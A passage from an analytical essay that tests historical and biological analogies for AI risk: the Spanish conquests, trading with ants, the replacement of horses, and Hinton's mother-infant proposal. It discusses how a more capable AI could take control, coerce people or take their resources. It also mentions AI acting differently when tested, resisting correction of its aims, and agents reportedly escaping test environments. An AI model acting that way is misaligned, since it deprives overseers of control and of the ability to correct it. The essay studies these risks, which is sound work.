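The critic thought the better lesson for AI was about pandemics, since an AI might engineer one and could not catch it. But an AI that did this would have to manage without the people who keep its computers running.

### What the allies wanted

The historian Matthew Restall is known for attacking the idea that a handful of Spaniards conquered Mexico by themselves. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, a reader cited Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to argue that the peoples of Mexico were never a single side. Many were enemies and wanted outside help against the strongest state nearby. The Tlaxcalans saw the siege of Tenochtitlan as the last campaign in their own long war, and the Spaniards as useful newcomers.

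Kokotajlo does not dispute that the allies did most of the fighting. He says they made up 98% of Cortés's army, and he counts the ability to win them over among the Spaniards' main advantages. But if the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés as much as he was using them, it is misleading to say that a small force defeated a large state. A large coalition defeated it, and the Spaniards, who were a small part of that coalition, ended up in control.

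The question remains why the Spaniards ended up in power rather than the Tlaxcalans. The Spaniards were divided too, and even fought a battle among themselves in 1520, yet no local ruler set one group against another and ruled over both. Kokotajlo credits this partly to the Spaniards' cunning in strategy and diplomacy but mostly to other factors, which he doesn't specify except to guess that the Spaniards were united in the ways that mattered. He traces the cunning to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro consulted Cortés before setting out, while the Incas seem to have known nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

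The Spanish also had continuing help from home, as more ships and men kept arriving, and later epidemics killed people who might have rebelled. Cortés and Pizarro got people to listen to them by claiming to speak for a powerful king, although the men Cortés could present as reinforcements in 1520 had come to arrest him. An AI that had escaped from a laboratory would have no such backing unless other AI systems took its side.

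Spanish control was also looser than "conquest" suggests. In the early years the Spaniards left most local rulers in place, worked through them and collected tribute by the existing methods. They had more trouble with the Maya, who had no single emperor to capture. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

The Tlaxcalans' decision to ally with the Spanish may be the most useful part of this history for thinking about AI. The Aztecs really were their enemies, so nobody had to deceive them about that, and the alliance did help them win. A company trying to beat a competitor, or a government losing a war, could have equally good short-term reasons to give an AI system more authority, and might regret the result even if it was right about its rival.

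### European deference in Asia and Africa

The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that Europeans had much of a military edge. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that the innovations that changed warfare within Europe were absent from its expeditions overseas. He thinks that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and especially by deferring to powerful non-Western states, a case he makes at length in *Empires of the Weak*. Hare's review of the book quotes his view that expansion was "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination". The New York Journal of Books' review notes that in Africa, for example, Europeans long kept to border posts and bought slaves from local chiefs.

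Sharman's account makes Afonso a less convincing example. According to the London Review Bookshop's summary of *Empires of the Weak*, he holds that Europeans gained supremacy at sea by default, because the local powers cared mainly about land and were largely indifferent to fighting and trading at sea. Portuguese India remained a handful of enclaves beside much larger empires, and it survived by spying, according to the Asian Review of Books' podcast with Jorge Flores, a historian of the colony. If Sharman is right, Afonso took places that the strongest states in Asia had little interest in defending, though doing so with a thousand men was still remarkable. He is the only one of Kokotajlo's three conquerors who had no help from disease, so much of the example's force depends on how strong his opposition was.

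Sharman may understate European advantages. By the 1790s the British East India Company had more revenue than any Indian state, and British naval power helped it defeat Mysore, one of its strongest rivals. But that was nearly three centuries after Afonso, so it is weak evidence that he had a comparable advantage.

These traders deferred to a Mughal emperor because he could have thrown them out. Their advantage was in ships, which were of little use against an army inland. So they also shouldn't be counted as highly capable agents who took orders from less capable ones.

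Kokotajlo's way of choosing cases raises another doubt. He had Cortés and Pizarro in mind, predicted that there would be others like them, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. This is some evidence of a pattern, but a search for famous conquerors will rarely turn up failures. When a listener asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas and mostly found little or starved. He said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. The Portuguese failed in China, where Chinese fleets drove their ships away from the south coast in 1521 and 1522. The successes were also not independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés.

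None of this refutes his claim that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region, because "occasionally" allows for many failures. But it means we cannot infer from the three cases how likely an attempt is to succeed, which anyone estimating the risk from AI would want to know.

### A small gap and a very large one

The Spaniards and the Aztecs had the same kind of brain. They differed in equipment, experience and immunity, and the people the Spaniards attacked could make up some of the difference. The Aztecs learned from their early defeats how to deal with cannon and horses, though not fast enough. Manco Inca's men, who had seen more of the Spaniards, destroyed whole columns of them. Because the defenders learned with experience, it mattered that the invaders moved quickly. Gorillas, by contrast, have had much longer to get used to rifles and have not become any better at dealing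 with them.

The conquests therefore support the claim that a modest edge can be enough to defeat an opponent that is divided, ill or taken by surprise. This bears on AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than people, which could arrive well before any superintelligence. A person who thinks superintelligence is impossible could still find the example of Cortés worrying. But small gaps can also close, and the Aztecs' victory in 1520 and the failure at Aden show that a small edge is often not enough.

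The second premise of the argument from the capability gap is about very large gaps. The inference that an enormous advantage must nearly always win, because a slight one sometimes does, is only as strong as the evidence that skill decided these wars. To the extent that smallpox or the ambitions of the Tlaxcalans decided them, nothing follows about what would have happened if the invaders had been far more skilled. The inference also assumes that the stronger side wants to conquer. Cortés and Pizarro had come for gold, land and people to work it, and nobody could have predicted from their intelligence, however great, whether they would want those things.

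In one respect, though, the conquests may make a large gap look safer than it would be. The Spaniards needed Tlaxcalan warriors to win and native labour afterwards, so they had to bargain with some of the people they meant to rule and had reason to keep many others alive. If the Tlaxcalans had turned Cortés away in the summer of 1520, his expedition would probably have ended there. A much more capable agent might have managed without such help.

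## Humans and ants

The Spaniards needed the Tlaxcalans and so bargained with them, and some people hope that an advanced AI would find it worthwhile to bargain with humans too. Others commonly answer that "we don't trade with ants". They reason that ants have nothing people want, and that if they did, people could simply take it. On this view, an AI as far above people as people are above ants would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

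This goes further than the second premise of the argument from the capability gap, because it implies that the weaker side will not be worth dealing with. If that were right, people would have no leverage over a superintelligence.

### What stops people trading with ants

Grace (2023) thinks the saying is wrong about ants, because they could do useful work for people. They could clean inside pipes and on the outside of tall buildings, carry glue into cracks, or search the walls of a house for smoke. Farmers have used ants to control pests since about AD 400. Ants could also agree to leave a kitchen so that nobody has to poison them.

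People could get almost none of this by force, because conquering an anthill would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs. Stealing can replace trade when the other side owns a finished object, but not when the benefit is work the ants have yet to do, such as cleaning a pipe.

Grace also estimates what ants would charge to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day. That much sugar would cost around $3, which she raises to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She assumes that a colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5 kg carcass in three weeks, or about 70 g a day. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a bread roll, about 50 g, so the colony could clear them for about $5 a day.

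The estimate is rough and ignores what the diners would think. But light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour in the United States, so even if the ants cost seven times as much as she guesses, a whole day of their work would cost no more than an hour of a human cleaner's. If she is even roughly right, the weaker side can still be useful despite an enormous gap in capability.

In her view, people and ants cannot make the deal because they cannot communicate. Nobody can tell ants which floor to clean or that they will get sugar for it, and ants may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If people could give the ants in a house even one message, that leaving at once would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

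AI systems can already talk to people, so the communication barrier between humans and ants would not arise. A superintelligence might have ideas that no human could follow, but Grace points out that it would not need them for a simple deal. For example, people would not have to explain economics to ants to offer them honey.

However, communication makes threats possible as well as trade. Force, like payment, fails to get work out of ants partly because they would not understand what they had to do to be spared or paid. People would understand, so an AI that could hire them could also coerce them.

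### Comparative advantage and its limit

Ants can do some jobs that people cannot, such as crawling through pipes. Grace accepts that people may eventually have no such speciality to offer AI, and she wonders whether an AI that learned to talk to ants might trade with them for longer than with us. But trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, as the economist David Ricardo argued in the early nineteenth century. Economists call this principle comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than the other party would.

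Suppose an AI and a person both want chips and meals, and each can spend an hour making one or the other.

| | Chips per hour | Meals per hour | Chips given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is far better at both tasks, but it could make 2 chips in the time it takes to make one meal. If meals trade at 1 chip each, both sides gain. The AI gets each meal for half the chips it would give up by cooking, and the person can make 2 meals in an hour and trade them for 2 chips, when she could have made only 1 chip herself in that time. If the AI became ten times faster at both tasks, it would still give up 2 chips for every meal it made, so it would still gain by trading with her.

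So far the example has ignored the land, energy and food the person needs to stay alive. Suppose the AI could use those resources to make 5 more chips an hour. She earns 2 chips an hour, so she cannot outbid it for them. Raising her prices would not be enough, because the AI will never pay more than 2 chips for a meal, which limits her to 4 chips an hour. Buying her meals saves the AI only 2 chips an hour, so it would gain more by taking the resources and cooking for itself.

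If the person owns the resources and somebody enforces her ownership, she can keep using them and also sell meals. In that case her property rights protect her, and trade only makes her somewhat richer. Those rights would matter more if the gap in capability widened. An AI that became ten times better at using her resources could make 50 chips an hour with them, while she could still earn at most 4 chips an hour by cooking.

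### Why the stronger side might take instead of trade

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering people who think superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. For an AI that could collect all of it, sparing Earth's share would be like the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Being able to afford the gift easily does not give Arnault a reason to make it.

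People also could not count on buying the sunlight from the AI. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault would enjoy it that much, he can buy one for less elsewhere. To buy Earth's sunlight, people would have to use it to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could produce with it. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage assumes that all the workers continue to exist, so it cannot guarantee that horses won't be sent to the glue factory after cars arrive. It also did not protect Native Americans, because Europeans could profit more from their land than from their labour.

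Yudkowsky is right about the arithmetic, but his conclusion also assumes that the AI would want nearly all the energy it could get and would not care about people at all. He defends the first assumption by saying that companies will keep building more tenacious systems because those solve harder and more profitable problems. His conclusion depends heavily on the second, because if sparing Earth means giving up so little energy, even slight concern for people might be enough. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted people to live could easily spare the energy. He estimates that running everyone's bodies takes 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. But he thinks nobody knows how to make an AI want people to live.

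*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a more basic objection. Ricardo's theory assumes that each side can refuse to trade and provide for itself, so neither will accept a deal that leaves it worse off. The essay imagines a version of Ricardo's example in which England conquers Portugal and a dictator decides who makes what. He would still divide the work efficiently, to get as much cloth and wine as possible, but he would also decide whether the Portuguese got any of the wine.

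If the work of the person in the example is worth less than what it costs to keep her alive, the AI has a reason to take her resources. If her work is worth more, the AI has a reason to keep her alive, but if she cannot refuse, it need not pay her more than she needs to keep working.

### Working horses as a test

Horses show what can happen when trade offers no protection, because they were useful workers and machines still replaced them. For a long time, though, new machines created more work for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history*, a 2025 essay by an economist, describes how a railway cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The number of working horses in England peaked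 at 3.25 million in 1901, according to a history quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* (The Geography of Transport Systems). Someone writing that year could have pointed to a century of mistaken predictions that steam would make horses obsolete.

The petrol engine could eventually do nearly all the jobs of horses and mules. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives 26.5 million horses and mules in the United States in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960. The number of tractors on American farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

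Horses were still useful for some farm work. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, found that in 1956 about a third of farms still used them for at least a day's work, mainly for light jobs such as planting. But two thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days, and the horses had to be fed year-round.

The land that fed the horses also had other uses. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, calculate that a mature farm horse needed the crops from about three acres a year. American horses and mules used about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, but only 5 million by 1960. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and turned most of the horses' pasture over to cattle. This closely resembles the example in which the AI can make 5 chips with the resources that keep the person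 alive.

The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, as *Learning more from horse employment history* notes, but horses' work still became worth less than their upkeep. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's own time had not become cheaper in the same way. So even if AI makes food and housing very cheap, wages may not always cover the cost of living.

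Yudkowsky's glue factory example is partly misleading, though. Federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, but by 1956 they took 49%, mostly for pet food. According to Olmstead and Rhode, many farmers kept their old animals after buying machines, partly because they were attached to them. So the numbers must have fallen largely because farmers didn't replace animals that died, at least at first.

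Horse numbers later recovered because people wanted horses to ride for pleasure. Kilby cites an industry estimate of 9.2 million horses in 2003, while a government survey a few years earlier found only 5.3 million horses, mules and donkeys. Even the lower figure is well above the low point around 1960.

### Whether people are in the horses' position

In *What about the horses* (2025), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people will do better than horses did. He says engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every task, while AI will be much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others. People, unlike horses, can also use new technology to become more productive.

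The first difference is doubtful. Horses can graze, recover from minor injuries and find their own way home, and no tractor of the period could do any of these. In 1956 horses still pulled the machines on about 12% of the acreage sown with corn and cotton planters, but on only 2% of the acreage sown with grain drills. The tractors' advantage varied by task, and horses declined anyway. The second difference is real, but it helps only if a person with a tool adds something that an AI with the same tool does not.

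The best case for lasting human work relies on scarce computing power. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who talks to patients while an AI reads their scans. Even if the AI could do the talking, the same computing power might diagnose thousands of other scans, so it makes sense to leave the conversation to her. The argument holds as long as there is too little computing power to do both. But companies can make more computers and run more copies of the AI on them. If energy or land limits the supply of computers, the energy or land that supports the radiologist becomes more valuable too.

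Matthew Barnett expects this kind of shortage to push wages down eventually. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he defines AGI as technology that can replace people in every kind of work. He thinks new inventions may raise wages for many years after AGI arrives, but that invention will slow as it nears physical limits, while land and energy stay scarce. Without assuming that any AI rebels, he guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

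Tabarrok's strongest point is that people own the AI systems, so they would have money to spend on things they prefer other people to make. An owner can live well without working, as many people with inherited money do. But according to the argument from the capability gap, people might not be able to keep control of property far more capable than they are. Ownership doesn't answer that argument unless something else secures people's ownership.

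Grace expects that AI may become very powerful well before it surpasses people at everything, if it ever does, which would leave people with niche uses for a while. One reply is that an AI able to take control would also be able to replace them. Human bodies and brains are the best possible equipment for very few goals, so an AI that kept people only for their work would have a reason to build something better. It might not be able to do so straight away, because AI systems still need people to build and run their hardware, and an AI could seize that hardware without being able to maintain it.

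Even if people stayed useful, they might have no say in how they were used. Horses did not choose their loads, even around 1900, when record numbers of them were at work. Beekeepers get honey and pollination from bees without the bees' agreement. Ants that could talk would be in a better position if they could refuse to clean a cafeteria until they received sugar, just as citizens can sometimes win concessions from a ruler who needs their work. But ants told to leave a house or be poisoned can gain by accepting the offer and still have no control over the house.

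## Mothers and infants

An AI with no use for people's work might still look after them because it cared about them, as parents look after babies. A baby cannot pay for its milk or force anyone to bring it, yet its mother gets up at night when it cries. Hinton calls the mother and baby the only case he knows of in which something much less intelligent controls something much more intelligent.

If Hinton has described the relationship between mothers and infants correctly, it shows that stronger agents disposed to let weaker ones steer them can exist, and it gives AI developers an example to copy. It does not refute the argument from the capability gap, which already makes an exception for such agents.

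### From warning to proposal

Hinton first used the example as a warning. The journalist Julia Conley reported that he told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that evolution had put a lot of work into letting the baby control the mother, but that this was "about the only example" he knew of a weaker agent controlling a more capable one. He estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within three decades.

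By August 2025, Hinton was proposing the mother-infant exception as a model for AI. Egan covered his talk at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton said companies would fail to keep AI submissive because much smarter systems would find ways around any restriction. He said developers should instead give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would still care about people after it had surpassed them. He saw no other good outcome ("If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me"), but he did not know how to give AI such instincts technically.

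*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) is a longer interview, published that December. Hinton said that the heads of technology companies picture themselves as bosses with a brilliant assistant who does all the work while they take the credit. He thought this arrangement was hopeless once the assistant is far more intelligent than the boss. He instead pictured people as babies and the AI as a mother that cares more about them than about itself. He had held this view for only a few months and admitted that he had not read all the earlier work on it.

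He returned to the idea several times in 2026 but did not claim that it was ready. At a conference in Toronto he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit. In August, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems, he said people might still manage to build in such care "because we're still in control", according to Egan's *Godfather of AI*. Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide* quotes him as saying that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they are given, not with human well-being. In October, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he argued that a caring AI would not want to remove its concern for people, even if it could rewrite its code.

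### How a baby gets its mother to act

Crying works partly because it is unpleasant to hear. It may also cause a nursing mother to start releasing milk. Pregnancy, birth and nursing change her levels of hormones such as oxytocin and prolactin, which make her more responsive to a baby and make caring for it more rewarding. The reward can be very strong. Mattson and colleagues found in 2001 that rats that had given birth eight days earlier preferred a chamber they associated with pups to one they associated with cocaine.

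Contact with infants, as well as hormones, can lead to caregiving. Female rats that have never been pregnant usually avoid pups or even attack them, but after about a week of living with pups most begin to lick them and carry them to the nest. Human parents also learn to care through looking after a child, and adoptive parents do so without having been pregnant.

Hinton mentioned social pressure too. Relatives and neighbours disapprove of a mother who ignores her baby, and the law may punish her. But social pressure can work against the baby. In *Women and children first*, a Times Higher Education profile, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy recalls that educated women of her mother's generation thought responding to a crying baby would teach it to cry more. These mothers presumably found the crying as unpleasant as anyone else does, but they believed they should sit through it.

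Several critics doubt that there is a maternal instinct to copy. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many women do not bond with their babies at once and that attachment often develops over time. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who wrote that men selling an image of motherhood had constructed the idea of a ready-made instinct and called it science. This is a good objection to the word "instinct", but a weaker one to the proposal itself. If mothers largely learn to care, that is encouraging for developers, who cannot give an AI hormones but can train it. However, a mother learns with a brain that evolution has prepared for the task, which an AI lacks.

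Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the idea sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, had summarised it as giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity", though the phrase was hers, not Hinton's. The argument does not need mothers in particular. Fathers who look after babies also undergo hormonal changes, the subject of Hrdy's *Father Time* (2024), and Hinton could have said "parent" throughout. Boran's stronger objection is that the real divide is one of power, because a few companies will decide whom their systems serve, and a machine devoted to its owners might do nothing for anyone else.

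She also endorses the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate it. But keeping people alive depends on whether the AI continues to protect them when its incentives change, not on whether it has a mother's feelings. Biology might be one way to make that protection last, but Thagard would have to show that it is the only way.

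### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how natural selection could favour such costly care. A gene that leads an animal to help its relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry copies of it. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

r × B > C

Here r is how closely the two are related, B is how many more offspring the recipient has because of the help, and C is how many fewer the helper has. Suppose a woman can nurse a sick child through a bad winter. If she does, the child will grow up to have 3 children it would not otherwise have had, but she will have 1 fewer.

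| The child is her | r | r × B | C | Does selection favour helping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| daughter | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | yes |
| niece | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | no |
| unrelated neighbour | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

The rule describes which dispositions spread over many generations, not a calculation that mothers make. The dispositions respond to cues such as crying, so care can extend to those who share no recent ancestor with the carer. LeCun, as quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, observes that people also befriend and nurture helpless or cute animals, even some that they might otherwise eat.

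An AI shares no genes with people and has no genes that could spread if it helped them. The evolutionary process that made mothers care for their infants will therefore not make an AI care for people. An AI could still care for them, as people care for kittens they adopt, but that disposition would have to come from training.

Developers, like the imagined gorillas that bred humans to bring them fruit, can reward only the behaviour they observe. Natural selection also acts on unobserved behaviour, since a rat that neglects her pups when nobody is watching still leaves fewer descendants. Hinton himself warned at Starmus that an AI might behave well only when it recognises a test. According to the newspaper ABC Color, he called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests.

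### When mothers do not care

Hinton told Zhao that mothers want the best even for a disabled child who will never be as smart as they are. Many do, but Hrdy has spent much of her career showing how much a mother's commitment depends on her circumstances. In *Mother Nature* (1999) she describes how mothers in many societies abandoned or neglected newborns, particularly when they were poor, had no help or had another small child to carry. Ape mothers in the wild very rarely abandon a healthy infant. Tamarins, small South American monkeys, normally rear their young with others' help, as humans do, and abandon infants more often when they are short of helpers.

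Hrdy argues that human babies need so much food and take so many years to raise that a mother could seldom manage alone. In an interview with Early Childhood Matters (2025), she called the lack of support for new mothers today "one of our societal failures".

Hrdy also reports that when a charity hospital in nineteenth-century Paris made poor women stay with their newborns for eight days, the share who went on to abandon their babies fell from 24% to 10%. The women were as poor as before, so she attributes the drop to the attachment that grew while they nursed.

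Hamilton's rule helps explain why care would be conditional. When food or help is short, C rises, and a mother who gives everything to one baby may lose the children she already has. An AI would not have inherited this trade-off, and a superintelligence could spare what people need far more easily than a poor mother in Paris. So Hrdy's evidence is not a reason to expect an AI's care to fail under pressure, but it does count against using mothers as proof that unconditional care is possible. Developers would need to produce care more dependable than evolution did, and they have no example of anyone doing so.

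### Whether an AI would keep its concern for people

Hinton's argument at Starmus starts with a tired mother. She might wish she could sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer without them. An AI that cared about people could likewise foresee that they would come to harm if it stopped caring, so it would choose to keep caring.

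The reasoning is sound for any agent that judges a change to its aims by the aims it already has. A man who loves his dog would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to it, even if the pill spared him walks in the rain. But a smoker would gladly take a pill that removed his craving for cigarettes. Both men have a strong drive, but only the first cares about something the pill would harm.

Hinton attributes both kinds of drive to mothers, saying that a mother cannot bear the sound of crying and that she genuinely cares about the baby. If only the noise bothered her, she could wear earplugs instead of feeding the baby. An AI trained to avoid signs of human distress might find it easier to hide the signs, or to stop noticing them, than to relieve the distress, and it would have no objection to losing the drive. Hinton's argument applies only to genuine concern for people, which is harder to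 train and to check for.

An AI that holds on to its aims would also hold on to mistaken ones. Suppose that developers meant an AI to care about people's well-being, but it came to care only about their physical safety. It might forbid mountaineering, and it would resist correction for the same reason that Hinton finds reassuring, since it could foresee that a corrected version would let people climb. The more firmly an AI holds on to its aims, the more important it is to get them right the first time.

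An AI with the right aims can still lose them without choosing to, for instance when further training changes it in ways nobody intended. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studies this problem in a small simulated world. Even a toy experiment is a start, because when Hinton was asked in November 2025 whether work on his idea had begun, he answered "Not really".

In Balogh's main simulation, people sometimes become thirsty, and a neural network called the child can either bring them water or continue a task that earns it a reward. The water may be poisoned, in which case the child must replace it first. Another network, the mother, judges the child's choices and intervenes when one would do harm. The child learns to reproduce the mother's judgements, and then the mother is removed. After that, a veto blocks any choice that the child's learned measure rates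 as too harmful, as long as a better one is available. The child caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, and in a second simulation it said nothing harmful in 270 episodes.

Balogh shows mathematically why he needed a veto on harmful choices and not just a discount. Suppose a discount cuts the value of every harmful choice to a fifth. A harmful choice worth 100 to the child is then still worth 20, which beats a harmless one worth 10. A veto removes the harmful choice however much it is worth. He also shows that a network whose objective ignores what happens to other people learns exactly the same behaviour whichever outcomes the designer labels as harmful, so concern for people has to come from outside that objective.

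The child keeps behaving well because it cannot remove the veto. Hinton's argument is about whether it would choose to keep the veto, and Balogh says he has no general result on that. He also did not test a child more capable than its mother. His design is closer to LeCun's proposal, in which AI can act only to achieve the goals people give it, within built-in guardrails such as empathy and subservience to humans. LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own, but Hinton expects a much smarter system to get around enforced subservience, so he wants one that would not try.

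Hinton does not expect every system to turn out well. At Ai4 in 2025 he said that most caring AIs would want to keep their maternal instinct, and he told Zhao that if one "rogue mother" wanted to harm the baby, only the other AI mothers could control her. People's safety would then depend on the caring AIs being able to stop the rogue ones, and people could do little to help.

### Whether the baby is in control

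If the disposition took hold and lasted, people might be safe, but they probably would not be in control. A baby can steer its mother a little without being in charge of her. It cries when it is hungry, stops when it has milk and cries again if the milk runs out, so it can correct what she does. But she decides what the crying means and how to respond, and she has the baby vaccinated however loudly it objects.

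When a mother and her infant disagree about weaning, the mother prevails. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a mother is equally related to her current baby and to the next one she might have, while the baby is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Selection therefore favours babies that keep demanding milk after the mother would do better to stop. Young monkeys and apes throw tantrums over weaning, which may delay it but do not prevent it.

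In his 2025 talk at Ai4, Hinton also made a less comforting comparison between adults and children, warning that AI might one day control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with sweets. Even an adult who loves the child can use her greater capability to get her way, and when the child is old enough to have its own plans, managing it is easier for her than obeying it.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) takes up the writer Brian Christian's observation that a carer often acts against what someone wants at the moment for the sake of their overall good. A parent who pulls a toddler back from the road is caring for him while refusing to defer to him. The better an AI understood people's interests, the more often it might find reasons to act against their wishes.

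An agent can also care for others while using them. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, compare a superintelligence to a shepherd, who protects the flock, looks after its welfare and sometimes culls it. People treat their pets almost as family and livestock as a resource. The sheep receive care without having control over the shepherd.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and long-standing friend of Hinton's, objects to the proposal for a related reason. She told CNN in 2025 that it was "the wrong way to frame it", because no human should be asked to give up their dignity or should choose to. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection makes sense because the babies in Hinton's comparison are not really in control, and his proposal gives up control in return for safety. But Li, who still describes AI as a tool,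 has not shown that people could keep both control and safety if AI became far more capable than they are. Hinton would give up control because he thinks they could not.

Parents normally expect to be needed less as their children grow up. Rousse cites work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik on how good caregivers help a child learn to act independently. People would not grow up to match a superintelligence, and they might even lose skills they already have. Russell calls this danger human enfeeblement and compares it to becoming passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Rousse thinks that if AI settled every question and removed every difficulty, people might also stop practising the skills by which they find things worth caring about and commit to them. They would then be less able to notice, or care, if AI was leading them in the wrong direction.

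An AI that cared about people's independence as well as their comfort might let them make decisions it thought foolish. Parents often do this with their adult children, though most could not stop a thirty-year-old son from marrying if they tried. An AI that could stop him but let him marry anyway would be fully deferring to him. Parents and adult children are a better model than mothers and babies for anyone who wants people to keep making their own decisions. But the son's only influence over his parents is their respect for his choices, so this is not a case of a much less capable agent controlling a much more capable one.

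### Whether mothers and babies are the only example

Readers who wrote to the Guardian in January 2025 objected to the word "only". They suggested viruses, and also slavery and political oppression.

Viruses influence people's behaviour without controlling it, as a flood or a bad harvest can. In 2020 a virus kept billions of people at home, but staying at home made it harder for the virus to spread, so people were acting against the virus's goals, if it had any.

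A baby also has some power over its mother before it is born. The human placenta grows into the wall of the womb and draws nutrients from the mother in ways that favour the fetus over her, according to the anthropology magazine SAPIENS, which says that no other primate fetus has so much control over its mother. The fetus has this control even if she doesn't care about it or know that she is pregnant. But it controls its food supply, not the decisions she makes as an agent.

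Some parasites take over their host's behaviour. An *Ophiocordyceps* fungus makes an infected ant leave its nest, climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto a leaf, where the ant dies and the fungus releases spores onto the ground below. Rats infected with *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats, lose much of their fear of the smell of cats. Neither parasite can correct its host if something goes wrong, because the fungus produces one fixed sequence of actions and *Toxoplasma* only makes some behaviour more or less likely. The jewel wasp comes closer to full control. It stings a cockroach in the brain, leaving it able to walk but unlikely to start walking by itself, then leads it by an antenna to a burrow and lays an egg on it. The wasp can change direction on the way, but wasps and cockroaches are not far apart in capability.

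The fungus and the ant are further apart in capability, and they show that a mindless thing can override an animal with a brain. The fungus works from inside the ant's body, by means that evolved through an enormous number of failures. Developers can also work from inside an AI, by directly changing the numbers that store what it has learned. This puts them in a better position than a baby, which can only cry. However, they have had only a few years of trial and error, they cannot yet predict well what most changes will do, and they can make changes only while they have access to the machines.

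The cuckoo complicates Hinton's example because its chick exploits parental care. The chick hatches in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and pushes out the other eggs. Davies, Kilner and Noble found in 1998 that its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of warblers and leads the foster parents to bring roughly as much food as they would for a full nest. Like a human baby, the chick gets what it needs from far more capable adults. Mothers and babies are therefore not quite the only example of a weaker agent influencing a stronger one, but the cuckoo relies on the same disposition to care for young and shows that others can exploit it. An AI that responded to signs of human need could end up serving whoever was best at producing those signs.

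Slavery is the clearest case of control among the readers' suggestions. Owners directed what enslaved people did, punished them and had runaways brought back. Many enslaved people were more able than their owners, so less capable agents can control more capable ones by force. But the capability gap between any two people is small compared with the one in the argument, and owners had weapons, laws and armed patrols. Hinton's later wording also excludes this case, because he told Zhao he meant *much* less intelligent things controlling much more intelligent ones.

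Slaveholders also tried to keep the people they enslaved from becoming more capable. When Frederick Douglass was a boy in Baltimore, Hugh Auld stopped his wife from teaching him to read, saying it would make him unfit to be a slave. Douglass learned anyway, and he later escaped. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to keep control of their systems while competing to make them as capable as they can.

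## Leaders and staff more able than they are

Hinton thinks the heads of technology companies deceive themselves when they picture AI as a brilliant assistant. LeCun thinks the picture is about right. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he wrote that "most people have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves", Futurism reported. Political, business and military leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are, so he saw no reason for people to feel threatened by leading smarter machines.

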